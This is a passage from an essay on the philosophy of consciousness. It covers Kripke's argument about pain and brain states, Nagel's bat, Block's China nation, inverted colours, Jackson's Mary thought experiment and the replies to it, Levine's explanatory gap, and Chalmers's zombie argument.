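Kripke also made this argument by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making creatures feel the heat takes a further step, but the heat exists without it. To create pain, it seems that God has to stimulate C-fibres and also make the stimulation hurt, since he could have made it tickle or feel like nothing. If that second step is needed, pain is not identical to C-fibre stimulation.

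Some philosophers had tried to avoid this by saying that a brain state is a pain only because of its causal role, which it might not have had. Kripke thought this was absurd because it implies that the very pain someone has now could have existed without being a pain, or a mental state of any kind. Functionalists who identify pain with having a state in that role, rather than with the brain state that fills it, escape this objection. But they still have to explain why it seems that something could fill the role without hurting.

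Physicalists usually answer Kripke by saying that pain and the brain state seem separable only because we think of them in very different ways. Nagel suggested one version of this reply in a footnote to *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). We imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state somewhat like pain, and we imagine a brain state by picturing how it would look, so we can always imagine one without the other, even if the pain is the brain state. Kripke had conceded that he had not ruled out every reply, though he thought his argument weighed heavily against the usual forms of materialism.

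### Nagel's bat

Nagel thought his footnote might explain why the connection between mind and brain seems accidental, but he also thought nobody understood how it could be necessary. His main example was the bat. Most people believe bats have experiences, since they are mammals, but most bats find their way by making high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes, which is unlike any sense we have. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, but this only tells her what it would be like for her to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

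Nagel claimed that nobody can understand what an experience is like without at least partly taking up the point of view of the creature that has it. This does not mean that only the bat can know what its experiences are like. People can often know what another person's experience is like, and a blind person who detects objects by clicking might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. We can understand physical facts, however, without sharing a particular point of view. Martians without sight could learn all about the physics of lightning, and we came to understand lightning better by ignoring how it looks to us. But if we ignore the bat's point of view, Nagel argued, we move further from understanding its experience.

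Nagel said it would be a mistake to conclude from the bat that physicalism is false, though people sometimes cite it as an argument for that. He thought there was some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes, and that we may have evidence for this without yet being able to understand it, much like an early Greek philosopher who has heard that matter is energy. In his example, someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If he knows that nobody has opened the safe, he has reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, although he has no idea how that could be.

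This caution seems right. Perhaps we need certain experiences to form certain concepts, as Broad thought about the smell of ammonia, and these concepts still refer to physical states. But the bat example weakens the comparison with lightning, because a theory of experience has to explain how things look, which physicists could leave to others when they explained lightning.

### A nation organised like a brain

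Block raised a more specific problem for functionalists by imagining that the government of China persuades a billion people to act out the workings of your mind for an hour. Each person has a radio and a simple rule to follow. For example, if satellites overhead display the letter G and a certain signal arrives, one citizen sends another signal and has the display changed to M. Radio links the citizens to an artificial body that sends them signals from its sense organs and moves as they direct. Together their rules make up the table that describes you. If your mental states are just states in this table, the nation can have all of them, including your toothache. Block thought it very doubtful that there would be anything it is like to be this system.

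The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that the job would take at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people, not a billion (reported in Sayan 1987, *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*). Nobody can picture that number, they argued, so our intuitions about a billion people are irrelevant. But Block only needs the system to be possible in the widest sense. And if each person did the work of a single neuron, it would take only about 86 billion people, the number of neurons in a human brain.

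Other functionalists accept that the nation would have experiences. They argue that we see no pain when we look at people with radios, just as Leibniz's visitor saw no perception when he looked at the parts of the mill, but that we would see none among neurons either. Block agreed that a lump of grey tissue does not look like something that would have qualia, but pointed out that we know brains have them because we have brains and qualia ourselves. This is a good reason to be more confident about brains than about the nation, but it gives us little reason to think that the nation feels nothing.

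Chalmers later gave a better argument on the functionalists' side. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. She still says that tomatoes look bright red, because her brain's functional organisation has not changed. If her experience gradually faded, she would be badly wrong about it even though her reasoning was working perfectly. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that her experience would stay the same. Even if he is right, this shows only that the same organisation comes with the same experience under our laws of nature, which many dualists can accept.

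Functionalists could also try to change their definition to exclude the nation. To exclude swarms of bees, Putnam had already stipulated that a creature that feels pain cannot consist of parts that are each organised to feel pain. Block answered by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. A traveller who lived for years on food from their part of the universe would come to consist mostly of these spaceships, yet it is hard to believe that she would stop feeling pain. If functionalists instead require a creature to share the details of human psychology, they risk excluding the octopus, which was Putnam's complaint against the identity theory.

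### Swapped colours

The nation seems to have the right organisation and no experience. In the seventeenth century, John Locke described a possible case in which two people have the same organisation but different experiences. Violets look to one man the way marigolds look to the other, and vice versa. Both men learned the word "blue" from things like violets and "yellow" from things like marigolds, so they use the words and sort flowers in the same way. If their colour experiences differ but have all the same causes and effects, functionalism leaves something out. The identity theory might still explain the difference, because the men's brains could differ. The case would refute physicalism in general only if the swap were possible between physical duplicates.

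Functionalists can reply that a swap of colour experiences would be hard to hide. The purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue, and dark yellow looks brown or olive while dark blue still looks blue. A man whose blue and yellow had changed places should therefore disagree with other people about which colours are alike. The swap could stay hidden only if some colours could trade places without changing any of the similarities between colours.

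*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports relevant data from an online study. The participants, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, most of them probably to red and green, judged how different pairs of colours looked. Each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs of 93 colours, so the researchers combined the answers of 128 people at a time to make a map for the group, with similar colours close together.

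They then compared the maps without giving their program the colour of each point. The program used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport to look for the pairing of points that best preserved the distances between them. This is like matching two unlabelled maps of a country using only the distances between towns. If one group's reds had occupied the position of the other group's greens, the program could have paired those reds with those greens. The researchers checked afterwards how often it had paired a colour with itself. They repeated each comparison with 20 random samples and got these averages.

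| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Same colour is in the top three | Same colour is in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The program did well within each kind of group and little better than chance between them. Kawakita and colleagues think this is probably because reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind groups' maps.

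The success within the typical groups suggests that colours are not symmetrical enough for a simple swap. If someone's red and green experiences had changed places and she judged similarity by how colours looked to her, her answers should differ from other people's. To that extent the functionalists are right. But the study does not rule out such people, because a group average could hide a few of them. As Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025), the study provides no information about individual differences. The team estimates that measuring them would require more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

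Testing individuals would not rule out the possibility that one person's colours all differ from another's but are related to each other in the same way, like a tune in a different key. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects for a reason like this to treating similar structures as evidence of the same experiences. Kawakita and colleagues also say that a matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. In other work, they matched the colour similarities produced by large language models with those of people with typical vision, but did not conclude that the models see colours.

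Brain scans have a similar limit. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports a study in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people's brains and used it to predict which colour a person was looking at. The responses varied little from person to person, but Bartels says this cannot show how it feels to see red. An identity theorist could disagree. She thinks that how red looks is a brain process, so similar processes would be good evidence that red looks similar to different people. A dualist who thinks that red could look different to two people with identical brains would need a further reason to conclude this, such as a law of nature connecting brains with experiences.

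## Since 1982: the scientist who has never seen colour

The psychology department at Monash University in Australia asked the philosopher Frank Jackson to give a lunchtime talk on why he was one of the few dualists left. He recalls in *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, that the talk became the first draft of *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). In that paper he imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns which wavelengths reach the eye from a ripe tomato, what they do to the retina and brain, and how this leads people to say "red". Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she was let out and saw a tomato. Her position was much like that of Broad's archangel, who could not predict the smell of ammonia.

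Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, gave a tighter version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people. This includes all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and the causal roles of people's mental states.
2. When she first sees red, she learns something about other people, namely what it is like for them to see red.
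3. So before her release she did not know everything there is to know about other people.
4. So there are truths about people that the physical account leaves out, and physicalism is false.

The argument is about other people because Mary had no experiences of red in the room, so there were no facts about them for her to miss. A physicalist can agree that her brain changes when she sees the tomato. But other people were seeing red while she studied their brains, and she seems to have missed something about their experiences. Jackson added that it doesn't matter whether she could have imagined red, because if physicalism is true, she should have known what seeing it was like without needing a good imagination. Nor was she just slow to draw conclusions, since more logic would not have told her what it was like.

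The 1982 paper had another character, Fred, who sees a colour nobody else can see. Jackson thought we could learn everything about Fred's brain and still not know what this colour is like. Everyone else is in Mary's position with regard to Fred, so the argument does not depend on her strange upbringing.

Paul Churchland objected that the argument would refute dualism as well. Suppose a dualist lectured Mary over the black-and-white television about ectoplasm, an imaginary non-physical substance, and the laws it obeys. She would still seem to learn something when she saw the tomato. Jackson replied that no dualist should expect such lectures to teach her everything about qualia. They could tell her that yellow differs from blue nearly as much as white differs from black, but much would be left out. Physics and functionalist psychology, he argued, can be taught in full without colour television.

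This is a good reply, but it assumes that lectures could teach Mary every physical fact. Owen Flanagan questioned this by separating the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the physical sciences can express everything. Mary's case might refute only the second claim. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it then becomes hard to say what makes a fact physical.

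### The blue banana

Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. In 1991 he imagined her captors trying to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. He thought she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour, because she knows exactly how blue things and yellow things affect a nervous system like hers. Patricia Churchland made a related point, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "Everything is a lot". When we imagine Mary, we probably imagine someone who knows today's textbooks and a great deal more. Even if we feel that this person would be surprised, we can conclude little about someone who knows everything.

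Even if Mary spots the trick, she may do so by noticing how she reacts to the banana and working out that it must be blue. She would then have formed a new idea of blue by seeing it, and connected it with what she already knew about the sky and wavelengths. In that case, she did not know what blue looks like while she was in the room, but Dennett's argument requires that she did.

A scientist blind from birth could learn the same neurophysiology as Mary, just as Nagel's sightless Martians could learn the physics of lightning, but it seems very unlikely that she could deduce from it what blue looks like. This is a judgement about a mind unlike any that has ever existed, and Patricia Churchland is right that we should not be very confident in it. Most philosophers, including most physicalists, nevertheless accept that Mary gains some kind of knowledge when she first sees colour.

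### Abilities and acquaintance

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis proposed that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. A person who has read every book about cycling still has to learn to ride, and what she learns need not be a fact that the books left out. Similarly, they argued, Mary becomes able to remember, imagine and recognise the experience of red, and having these abilities is all there is to knowing what it is like. Lewis argued that the only alternative was that experience gives us a special kind of information that rules out possibilities physics leaves open, which would be incompatible with physicalism. He preferred the ability account because he thought abilities could explain everything this information was supposed to explain.

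Jackson agreed that Mary gains abilities but doubted that they are all she gains. Suppose that in the room she once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing the tomato, she first thinks she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from a single case. In the end she decides she does know. Her abilities stay the same while she goes back and forth, so she seems to be wondering about a fact rather than about her abilities. Jackson admitted he could not prove this.

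The philosopher Brian Loar pointed out that we can also reason from what an experience is like. Mary might think, "If this is what people see when they look at blood, I understand why they use the colour for warnings." An ability can't be the condition in an "if" sentence, because it is neither true nor false. A physicalist could answer that "this" in Mary's thought refers to a physical state of her brain. That may be right, but then Mary has a new thought that can be true or false, which is more than Nemirow and Lewis wanted to allow.

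Someone can also, it seems, have the ability to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like, or the reverse. Earl Conee imagined Martha, who is very good at visualising shades that lie between ones she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy and fire red, both of which she has seen. She can now imagine cherry red, but until she does, she does not know what it is like to see it. Conversely, someone with no visual imagination could stare at a green wall and know what seeing green is like. So knowing what an experience is like can't just be the ability to imagine it. Brie Gertler argues that it isn't the ability to recognise the experience either, since knowing what an experience of red is like explains why people can recognise it, and not the other way round.

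Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went further and argued that know-how is itself knowledge of facts. On their view, someone who knows how to imagine red knows of a particular method that it is a way to imagine red. Yuri Cath replied that Mary could already have known this fact theoretically and only now come to know it practically. If so, she would be in a new state of knowledge without learning anything new about the world.

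Conee suggested that Mary becomes acquainted with red. You can read everything about a person without having met them, and then meet them without learning any new facts. If qualia are physical properties, Mary could have known all about the look of red without being acquainted with it, because the most direct way to be aware of such a property is to have an experience that has it. Gertler objects that physicalists cannot explain why having the experience should be the most direct way to be aware of the property.

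Martine Nida-Rümelin described a case that is a problem for both proposals. Marianna grows up in a black-and-white room and then moves to one with abstract paintings and brightly coloured furniture, but without bananas, pictures of the sky or anything else from which she could work out which colour is which. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide. She wonders which of them looks the way a clear sky looks to other people and guesses, say, the red one. Her guess is wrong, although she is already acquainted with all four colours and can remember and imagine them. She corrects it when she goes outside and sees the sky. She therefore learns a fact that neither acquaintance with the colours nor the ability to remember and imagine them had given her.

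For this reason, many physicalists accept that Mary gains factual knowledge but say that she already knew the fact in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice, but who may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he finds out that he himself is in Amsterdam, he learns something, but arguably he already knew that fact. Likewise, Marianna could have known all along that a clear sky puts people into a certain brain state. When she goes outside, she learns the same fact through a concept that she could get only by being in that state herself.

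This explains why Mary seems to learn a new fact even if she does not. The dualist's answer is close to Max Black's objection to Smart. If Mary's new concept picks out the experience by how it feels, the feeling may be a non-physical property that she did not know about. Whether physicalists can avoid this conclusion depends on their theory of how people think about their own experiences, which they worked out in detail only from about 1990.

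### Why Jackson changed his mind

In 1982 Jackson believed that qualia have no physical effects, as Huxley had believed about consciousness in general. He thought honest dualists had to accept this because we know enough about the physical world to know that qualia do not, for example, cause a philosopher to write that physics leaves them out. He later called his defence of this view "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

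Jackson's view that qualia have no physical effects is particularly awkward for the story of Mary. When she sees the tomato she may say "Wow!", but on this view she would have said it even if red had looked like nothing at all. Her surprise was supposed to show that she had discovered a non-physical property, yet if Jackson is right, that property did not cause her surprise.

In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson turned this into an argument. He proposed a rough rule that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Seeing red leaves a memory trace that sustains Mary's knowledge of what red is like. Since the whole process has a physical explanation, what she learns should not go beyond the physical. He added that it had always been a mistake to say that someone must see red to know what it is like, because a false memory trace would be enough.

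Jackson's earlier paper had contained a possible reply. One newspaper's report of an event can be good evidence that another newspaper also reported it, even though neither report caused the other, because the event caused both. Similarly, a brain state might cause both a quale and our belief in it, which would make the belief evidence of the quale. Jackson now answered that we can trust the newspaper inference only because we know how newspapers work, and we know that because their reports affect us. If qualia have no effects, we could not learn that brain states cause them.

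This is a serious problem for epiphenomenalists, and it comes up again when we ask whether beliefs about experience are justified. It is less of a problem for interactionists, who can hold that the look of red does make Mary say "Wow!", but Jackson dismissed interactionism in a single sentence. His argument also gave him a reason to think that Mary does not learn a non-physical fact. He says that for a while he was sure the original argument contained a mistake but did not know what it was.

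### Experience as representation

Jackson found his answer in representationalism, the view that what an experience is like depends on how it represents things as being. A painting can represent a dragon although there is no dragon in the paint. Similarly, when a tomato looks red to Mary, her experience represents the tomato as being a certain way. Nothing in her head has to be red, and she does not have to encounter a special property of redness. In a 2003 paper, excerpted in University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009), Jackson blamed the appeal of the knowledge argument on confusing the properties an experience represents with properties that something actually has. Place had made a similar complaint about the supposed green patch in an after-image.

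A representationalist still has to say what an experience of red represents objects as being like. Jackson told The Philosophers' Magazine that it represents an object as strikingly like blood, strikingly unlike the sky, closer to pink things than to black ones, and apt to grab our attention. If the surfaces of objects are related in these ways, Mary could have learned this in her room. If they are not, colour is a useful illusion, and seeing the tomato does not teach her a truth about it. Jackson suggested that he believed in the illusion only some of the time.

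Jackson also tried to explain why Mary seems to learn more. It usually takes work to find out how things are related. For example, you have to collect a lot of information to know whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year. But you can see straight away that a ball is round, which is a property the ball has in itself. Jackson suggested that experience gives us complicated information about relations and causal roles just as quickly, so we mistake it for information about something that exists in itself. Since it clearly isn't information about the inner nature of anything physical, we conclude that it must be about something non-physical.

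On this account, Mary's new experience represents the tomato's colour immediately, as inseparable from its shape, and along with much detail about where things are and how they move. It also plays the right functional role. According to the extracts in University at Buffalo, Jackson thought Mary is wrong if she believes she has discovered something new about the world. Knowing what the experience is like is presumably just being able to recognise, remember and imagine it. So he ended up close to Lewis, whose proposal he had resisted in 1986.

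Jackson did not think that physical facts settled the look of red in every possible world. He compared qualia with motion. If moving is just being in different places at different times, then someone who knew where a ball was at every moment could deduce everything about its motion. She could not do so in a world where motion was a further property that explained the changes of place. He thought that our world was the simpler kind for both motion and qualia.

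The account shows how Mary could be in a new state without meeting a new property, but it is less clear that it explains the look of red. The interviewer, James Garvey, wondered what a pang of regret was supposed to represent. A more general difficulty is that a system could apparently represent a tomato immediately and in rich detail, and use this information to guide its behaviour, without there being anything it is like for it to do so. Jackson would reply that once a state has the right content and the right role, nothing is missing. But the original argument was about whether anything is missing, and he is confident of the answer mainly because a non-physical extra would have no effects.

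### The nearest real cases

Knut Nordby was a Norwegian psychologist who studied colour vision and was a complete achromat, a person who sees no colours at all. In a personal account of his condition, he wrote that his knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him to understand what colours are like. Like Mary before her release, he had studied colour without seeing it, but he never came to see it. His testimony supports the common-sense view that knowing a great deal of science is not enough to understand what colours are like, though unlike Mary he did not know all of the science.

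More recently, doctors have given some achromats gene therapy to make the cone cells in their eyes work. In a study published in 2023, McKyton and colleagues tested four people who had received the treatment in one eye. The patients did not report a dramatic change, and they showed no colour vision on standard tests. But they consistently said that red objects on a dark background looked different from before, and in specially designed tests they could detect a coloured target only with the treated eye. So a real Mary might not see red as other people do when she left her room, because her brain would have had no practice with colour signals. Defenders of the thought experiment can stipulate that her visual system works normally.

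In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) came closer to producing a real Fred. Human eyes normally have three types of cone, which respond best to long, medium or short wavelengths. Any light that excites the medium cones also excites at least one of the other types, so the brain does not normally receive a signal from medium cones alone. The researchers mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of each subject's retina, tracked the eye's movements, and fired about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second at chosen cells. When they aimed only at the medium cones, the subjects saw a colour the team named "olo".

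Five subjects made 222 colour matches in all. To match olo with the nearest light of a single wavelength, between 501 and 512 nanometres, every subject had to dilute olo with white. Since that light was already the most saturated teal they could normally see, olo lay outside the normal range. The subjects rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the single-wavelength lights. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cones away from their targets, the effect disappeared and subjects saw the laser's ordinary colour. By the team's estimate, about two-thirds of the light the cones captured still leaked to neighbouring cells, so nobody has yet seen what pure stimulation of the medium cones would look like. Two of the subjects were co-authors of the study. According to Eyefox's *Researchers Stimulate Retina to Reveal Never-Before-Seen Color*, they knew its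 purpose but not the specifics of what they would see.

The experiment shows that a physical theory of the eye can predict that people will see a colour nobody normally sees, and roughly how it will compare with familiar ones. The subjects called it "teal" or "blue-greenish". Someone who has seen teal can probably form some idea of a more intense version, much as Martha could with cherry red, but Mary has seen only black, white and grey and so has no colours to start from.

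None of these cases tests the premise that Mary knows everything physical. If Nordby did not know what red looks like, or if olo surprised the people who saw it, a physicalist can always say that they lacked some physical knowledge. Even a real Mary would settle only part of the dispute. If the tomato did not surprise her, that would be strong evidence against Jackson's original argument. If it did, only people who agree with Dennett would have been wrong. Lewis, Conee and those who think she learns an old fact in a new way all expect her to be surprised, and an experiment could not show which of them had described it correctly.

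### The blind neuroscientist

In February 2026 the philosopher Walter Veit published an essay arguing that science can explain consciousness. Philip Goff, a panpsychist who thinks some form of experience belongs to the basic constituents of the world, replied in the comments. Goff asked about a neuroscientist who has been blind from birth and will never know what it is like to see red. He claimed only that there is something about the experience of seeing red that science cannot discover from the outside, not that people are infallible about their own experiences or know the nature of consciousness in every creature. Veit (2026) collected the exchange that December in *My Debate With Philip Goff* and wrote that he did not think there was a real winner.

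In the comments under his essay, Veit replied that a blind neuroscientist could learn something about colour vision, and would not be as clueless as a blind person who had never read any of the research. He thought that Donald Griffin and other scientists who studied bats understood what it is like to be a bat much better than most people do. Goff agreed that the neuroscientist could learn about the structure of colour experience, presumably including the fact that red is closer to orange than to green. But he asked whether she would know the "qualitative character" of red.

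Veit also argued against Goff that either science fails to explain the real nature of non-conscious things too, or it sometimes explains the fundamental nature of things and so might explain that of consciousness. This is a reasonable challenge to panpsychists, some of whom say that physics never reveals what matter is in itself. But as Goff pointed out, it does not answer the question about red.

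In *Is consciousness everywhere*, Veit (2026) says that nobody should have expected scientists to solve consciousness completely in 50 years, when they do not yet fully understand a single neuron. That is a good answer to people who think slow progress shows that science has failed, but it does not help with Mary, who already has the completed science. Goff does not expect neuroscience to decide the matter. In Conscience and Consciousness' *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018), he argued that its findings are neutral between materialism, dualism and panpsychism, whose supporters interpret the same data differently.

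One reader suggested that scientists might find and repair the cause of the neuroscientist's blindness, so that science would give her the experience. The reply in the thread was that a scientific description still leaves out some information about consciousness. Everyone can agree that reading a description of seeing red does not make a blind person see red, just as reading about a fever does not raise anyone's temperature. Goff needs the further claim that the description leaves out a truth about the experience. Veit could accept that the neuroscientist lacks the experience and still deny that her science is missing any truth about it.

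## Since 1983: the explanatory gap and the zombie argument

A physicalist can admit that Mary's science would not tell her what red is like and still hold that experiences of red are physical. The American philosopher Joseph Levine made the same distinction about pain in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). He asked what we would learn if we discovered that pain is the firing of C-fibres, which was Kripke's example.

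Discovering that pain is the firing of C-fibres would explain how pain protects us from injury. When someone steps on a nail, it excites nerve endings, which excite her C-fibres, which make her pull her foot away. But the discovery would not explain why the firing hurts. As far as anyone can tell from its physical properties, the firing might just as well have tickled or felt like nothing. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

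Levine argued that "heat is the motion of molecules" leaves no explanatory gap. People already thought of heat as whatever makes mercury expand, makes some gases rise and makes us feel warm. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules can have these effects, which leaves nothing more to understand about heat. The feeling of warmth raises the same problem as pain, because it is an experience.

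Kripke had concluded that pain is not C-fibre firing, because it seems that either could exist without the other. Levine thought the explanatory gap accounts for this impression. As long as we cannot see why the firing should hurt, we can easily imagine it not hurting, whether or not that could really happen. He therefore wrote that his version of the argument, which concerns what we can explain, does not show that materialism is false.

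A physicalist might answer that it is just a basic fact that C-fibre firing hurts. Physicists do not derive the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity, from any deeper law, and few people think this leaves something out. Levine accepted a basic fact about gravity, but he found it odd that there should be basic facts about pain, which occurs only in highly organised creatures. He thought that if materialism is true, some physical mechanism should make everything at that level intelligible. Smart had made much the same complaint against dualists when he refused to believe in a basic law connecting a sensation to billions of neurons. Levine admitted, however, that he had no general theory of when it is reasonable to demand an explanation.

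The gap also makes it hard to know which creatures are in pain. Suppose we meet aliens who behave just as we do when hurt, but whose nervous systems are hydraulic, with "D-valves" that open where our C-fibres fire. They feel no pain if pain is C-fibre firing, but they do if pain is either C-fibre firing or the opening of D-valves, and everything we know about human pain fits both hypotheses. If we knew which feature of the firing made it hurt, we could check whether the opening of the valves shared it. Levine considered this a very undesirable consequence of materialism, but dualists have the same difficulty, because they do not know whether the laws of nature connect pain with fibres alone or with valves as well.

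Levine was at first neutral about what exists. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he increasingly doubted that physicalists could meet the demand for an explanation, and he has moved towards strong emergentism, the view that experience is something new that arises from the physical.

### Structure and function

Chalmers gives a general argument that no physical theory could close the gap.

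1. A physical theory can explain only structure and function.
2. Someone who has explained all the structure and function has not yet explained experience.
3. So no physical theory can explain experience.

Chalmers uses "structure" to mean how things are arranged in space and time, or in the more abstract spaces that physicists use, and "function" to mean what things do. For example, physicists describe an electron's charge by how the electron affects other charged things and how they affect it. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced much stranger structures and laws, but they still describe how things are arranged and how they change. A perfect reasoner could deduce from such facts how a hurricane forms or a cell divides, because these too are matters of arrangement and change. Chalmers thinks Mary could not deduce what it is like to see red because that is not a matter of arrangement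 and change.

One could try to explain experience physically in two steps: physical facts might explain how the brain represents a tomato, and seeing the tomato might just be representing it in the right way, as Jackson came to believe. Chalmers replies that "represent" has two meanings. In one sense, a brain represents a tomato if it responds to it and guides behaviour accordingly, as a fruit-sorting machine might. Physics can explain this kind of representation, but that leaves the experience unexplained. In the other sense, representing a tomato means having a conscious experience as of a tomato, which physics has not explained.

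Dennett aimed his comparison with vitalism at the second line. Chalmers answered that vitalists doubted only whether matter could perform the functions of life. Even Broad, who thought living bodies might need laws of their own, held that being alive just means behaving in certain ways. If someone had accepted a full account of growth and reproduction but still asked why the organism was alive, we would have had no reason to think anything was left to explain.

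Paul Churchland suggests that someone in Goethe's time might have argued in the same way that physics could never explain luminescence. Chalmers replies that the only thing such a person could have thought physics left out is what it is like to see light, which physics still hasn't explained.

These are good answers, and they leave physicalists without a clear precedent. They do not show that experience is more than a function, since experience could be the first thing that seemed to be more than a function but wasn't. Even if the whole argument is sound, it establishes only the explanatory gap that Levine had already described. To conclude that experience is nonphysical, Chalmers needs to add that whatever physics cannot explain is not physical. The zombie argument is another way of arguing that experience is nonphysical.

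### The zombie argument

Lange had imagined an unfeeling copy of our world in the nineteenth century, before such creatures were called zombies, and in 1931 the philosopher G. F. Stout used a similar idea to argue against epiphenomenalism. He wrote that if feelings do nothing, human bodies could have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism without anyone ever having an experience, which he thought common sense would find incredible. Robert Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism in 1974, as he recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, and Chalmers developed the argument most fully in a 1996 book.

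Let P again be all the microphysical truths about the world, and let Q be a truth about experience, for example, that the driver at the traffic light is experiencing red.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, and dualists usually think that the laws of nature rule them out. The argument requires only that zombies could have existed under other laws. It also works without zombies. If the driver could have had an exact physical duplicate who saw the light as a slightly different red, then the physical facts do not fix all the facts.

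Chalmers counts something as conceivable only if even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out a priori. A flying pig almost certainly passes this test. Someone who has not studied much mathematics can suppose that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is a fraction of two whole numbers, but this is not conceivable in Chalmers's sense, because it can be proved impossible.

Type A physicalists reject line 1. They think anything with all the functions of a conscious brain is conscious, and that we would see this if we thought about it clearly enough. Type B physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Type C physicalists say zombies seem conceivable to us now but would not to someone who knew more or reasoned better. Daniel Stoljar, for instance, argues that we probably don't know all the relevant physical facts, so we cannot properly conceive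 of a duplicate that shares them. Chalmers replies that if the unknown facts are about structure and function, they will leave the gap open, and if they are about something else, they go beyond what people normally mean by physics.

Chalmers supports line 1 with a variant of Block's nation. Suppose tiny people took over the work of your neurons, each using a phone to send and receive one neuron's signals. Some functionalists think this system would be conscious. Chalmers needs only for the question to be open, not for them to be wrong. If we can conceive of the system without consciousness, he asks, why should its lack of consciousness become inconceivable when we put neurons back in place of the people? This should persuade anyone who finds the first case conceivable. Type A physicalists will say that they don't find it conceivable, or that it only seems so because nobody can keep track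 of what so many tiny people are doing.

### Water and XYZ

Type B physicalists compare zombies to water that is not H2O, which is conceivable but, if Kripke is right, impossible. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers responds by asking what we conceive of in the case of water.

He uses Putnam's example of an imagined world just like ours except that the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. Whether the sentence "water is not H2O" is true there depends on how we think of that world.

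We can treat a world whose lakes contain XYZ as a hypothesis about our own world, which Chalmers calls considering the world as actual. If chemists announced that our lakes had contained XYZ all along, we should conclude that water is XYZ, not H2O.

Alternatively, we can take as settled that our lakes contain H2O, and think of the imagined world as a way things might have been. If Kripke is right, the lakes in that world would have contained something that looked and tasted like water but wasn't water, and water would still have been H2O. Chalmers calls this considering the world as counterfactual.

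| Sentence | XYZ world considered as actual | XYZ world considered as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| "Water is H2O" | False | True |
| "Water is not H2O" | True | False |
| "The lakes contain a clear liquid" | True | True |

So when we conceive that water is not H2O, we imagine something possible, such as lakes that contain XYZ. Our only mistake is to conclude that water could have been something other than H2O. Chalmers thinks that all of Kripke's examples work this way. He proposes the general principle that if even a perfect reasoner could not rule out a statement a priori, some possible world makes it true when we consider that world as actual.

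If zombies are conceivable, then some possible world, considered as actual, has our physics but not our experiences. A physicalist can still hope that we have misdescribed that world, as we misdescribed the one with XYZ. We might have been wrong about its experiences or its physics.

Chalmers follows Kripke in thinking that we cannot be wrong about our experiences. Something can look like water without being water, but whatever feels like pain is pain, and a world where nothing feels like pain contains no pain, whichever way we consider that world. Schroer doubts that our concepts of experience work like this. Chalmers argues that he does not need the assumption. If there could be pain in a world where nothing feels like pain, the feeling would still be missing, so the feeling would be nonphysical even if the pain was not. This argument is close to Max Black's objection to Smart.

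However, we might be wrong about the physics of the imagined world. Perhaps "mass" is like "water" and names whatever in our world resists acceleration and attracts other bodies. In the imagined world, something else, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do these things. Every statement in our physics would be true of that world if it turned out to be the actual one. But considered as a counterfactual alternative to ours, it would contain schmass instead of mass, so its inhabitants would not be true physical duplicates of us. If that is why they have no experiences, then our own experiences depend on what mass is in itself and not only on what it does. The complete zombie argument leaves open this view, which is called Russellian monism after Bertrand Russell.

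1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If so, some possible world makes "P and not Q" true when we consider it as actual.
3. If some world does, then either some possible world also makes "P and not Q" true when we consider it as counterfactual, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If some possible world makes "P and not Q" true when we consider it as counterfactual, physicalism is false.
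5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

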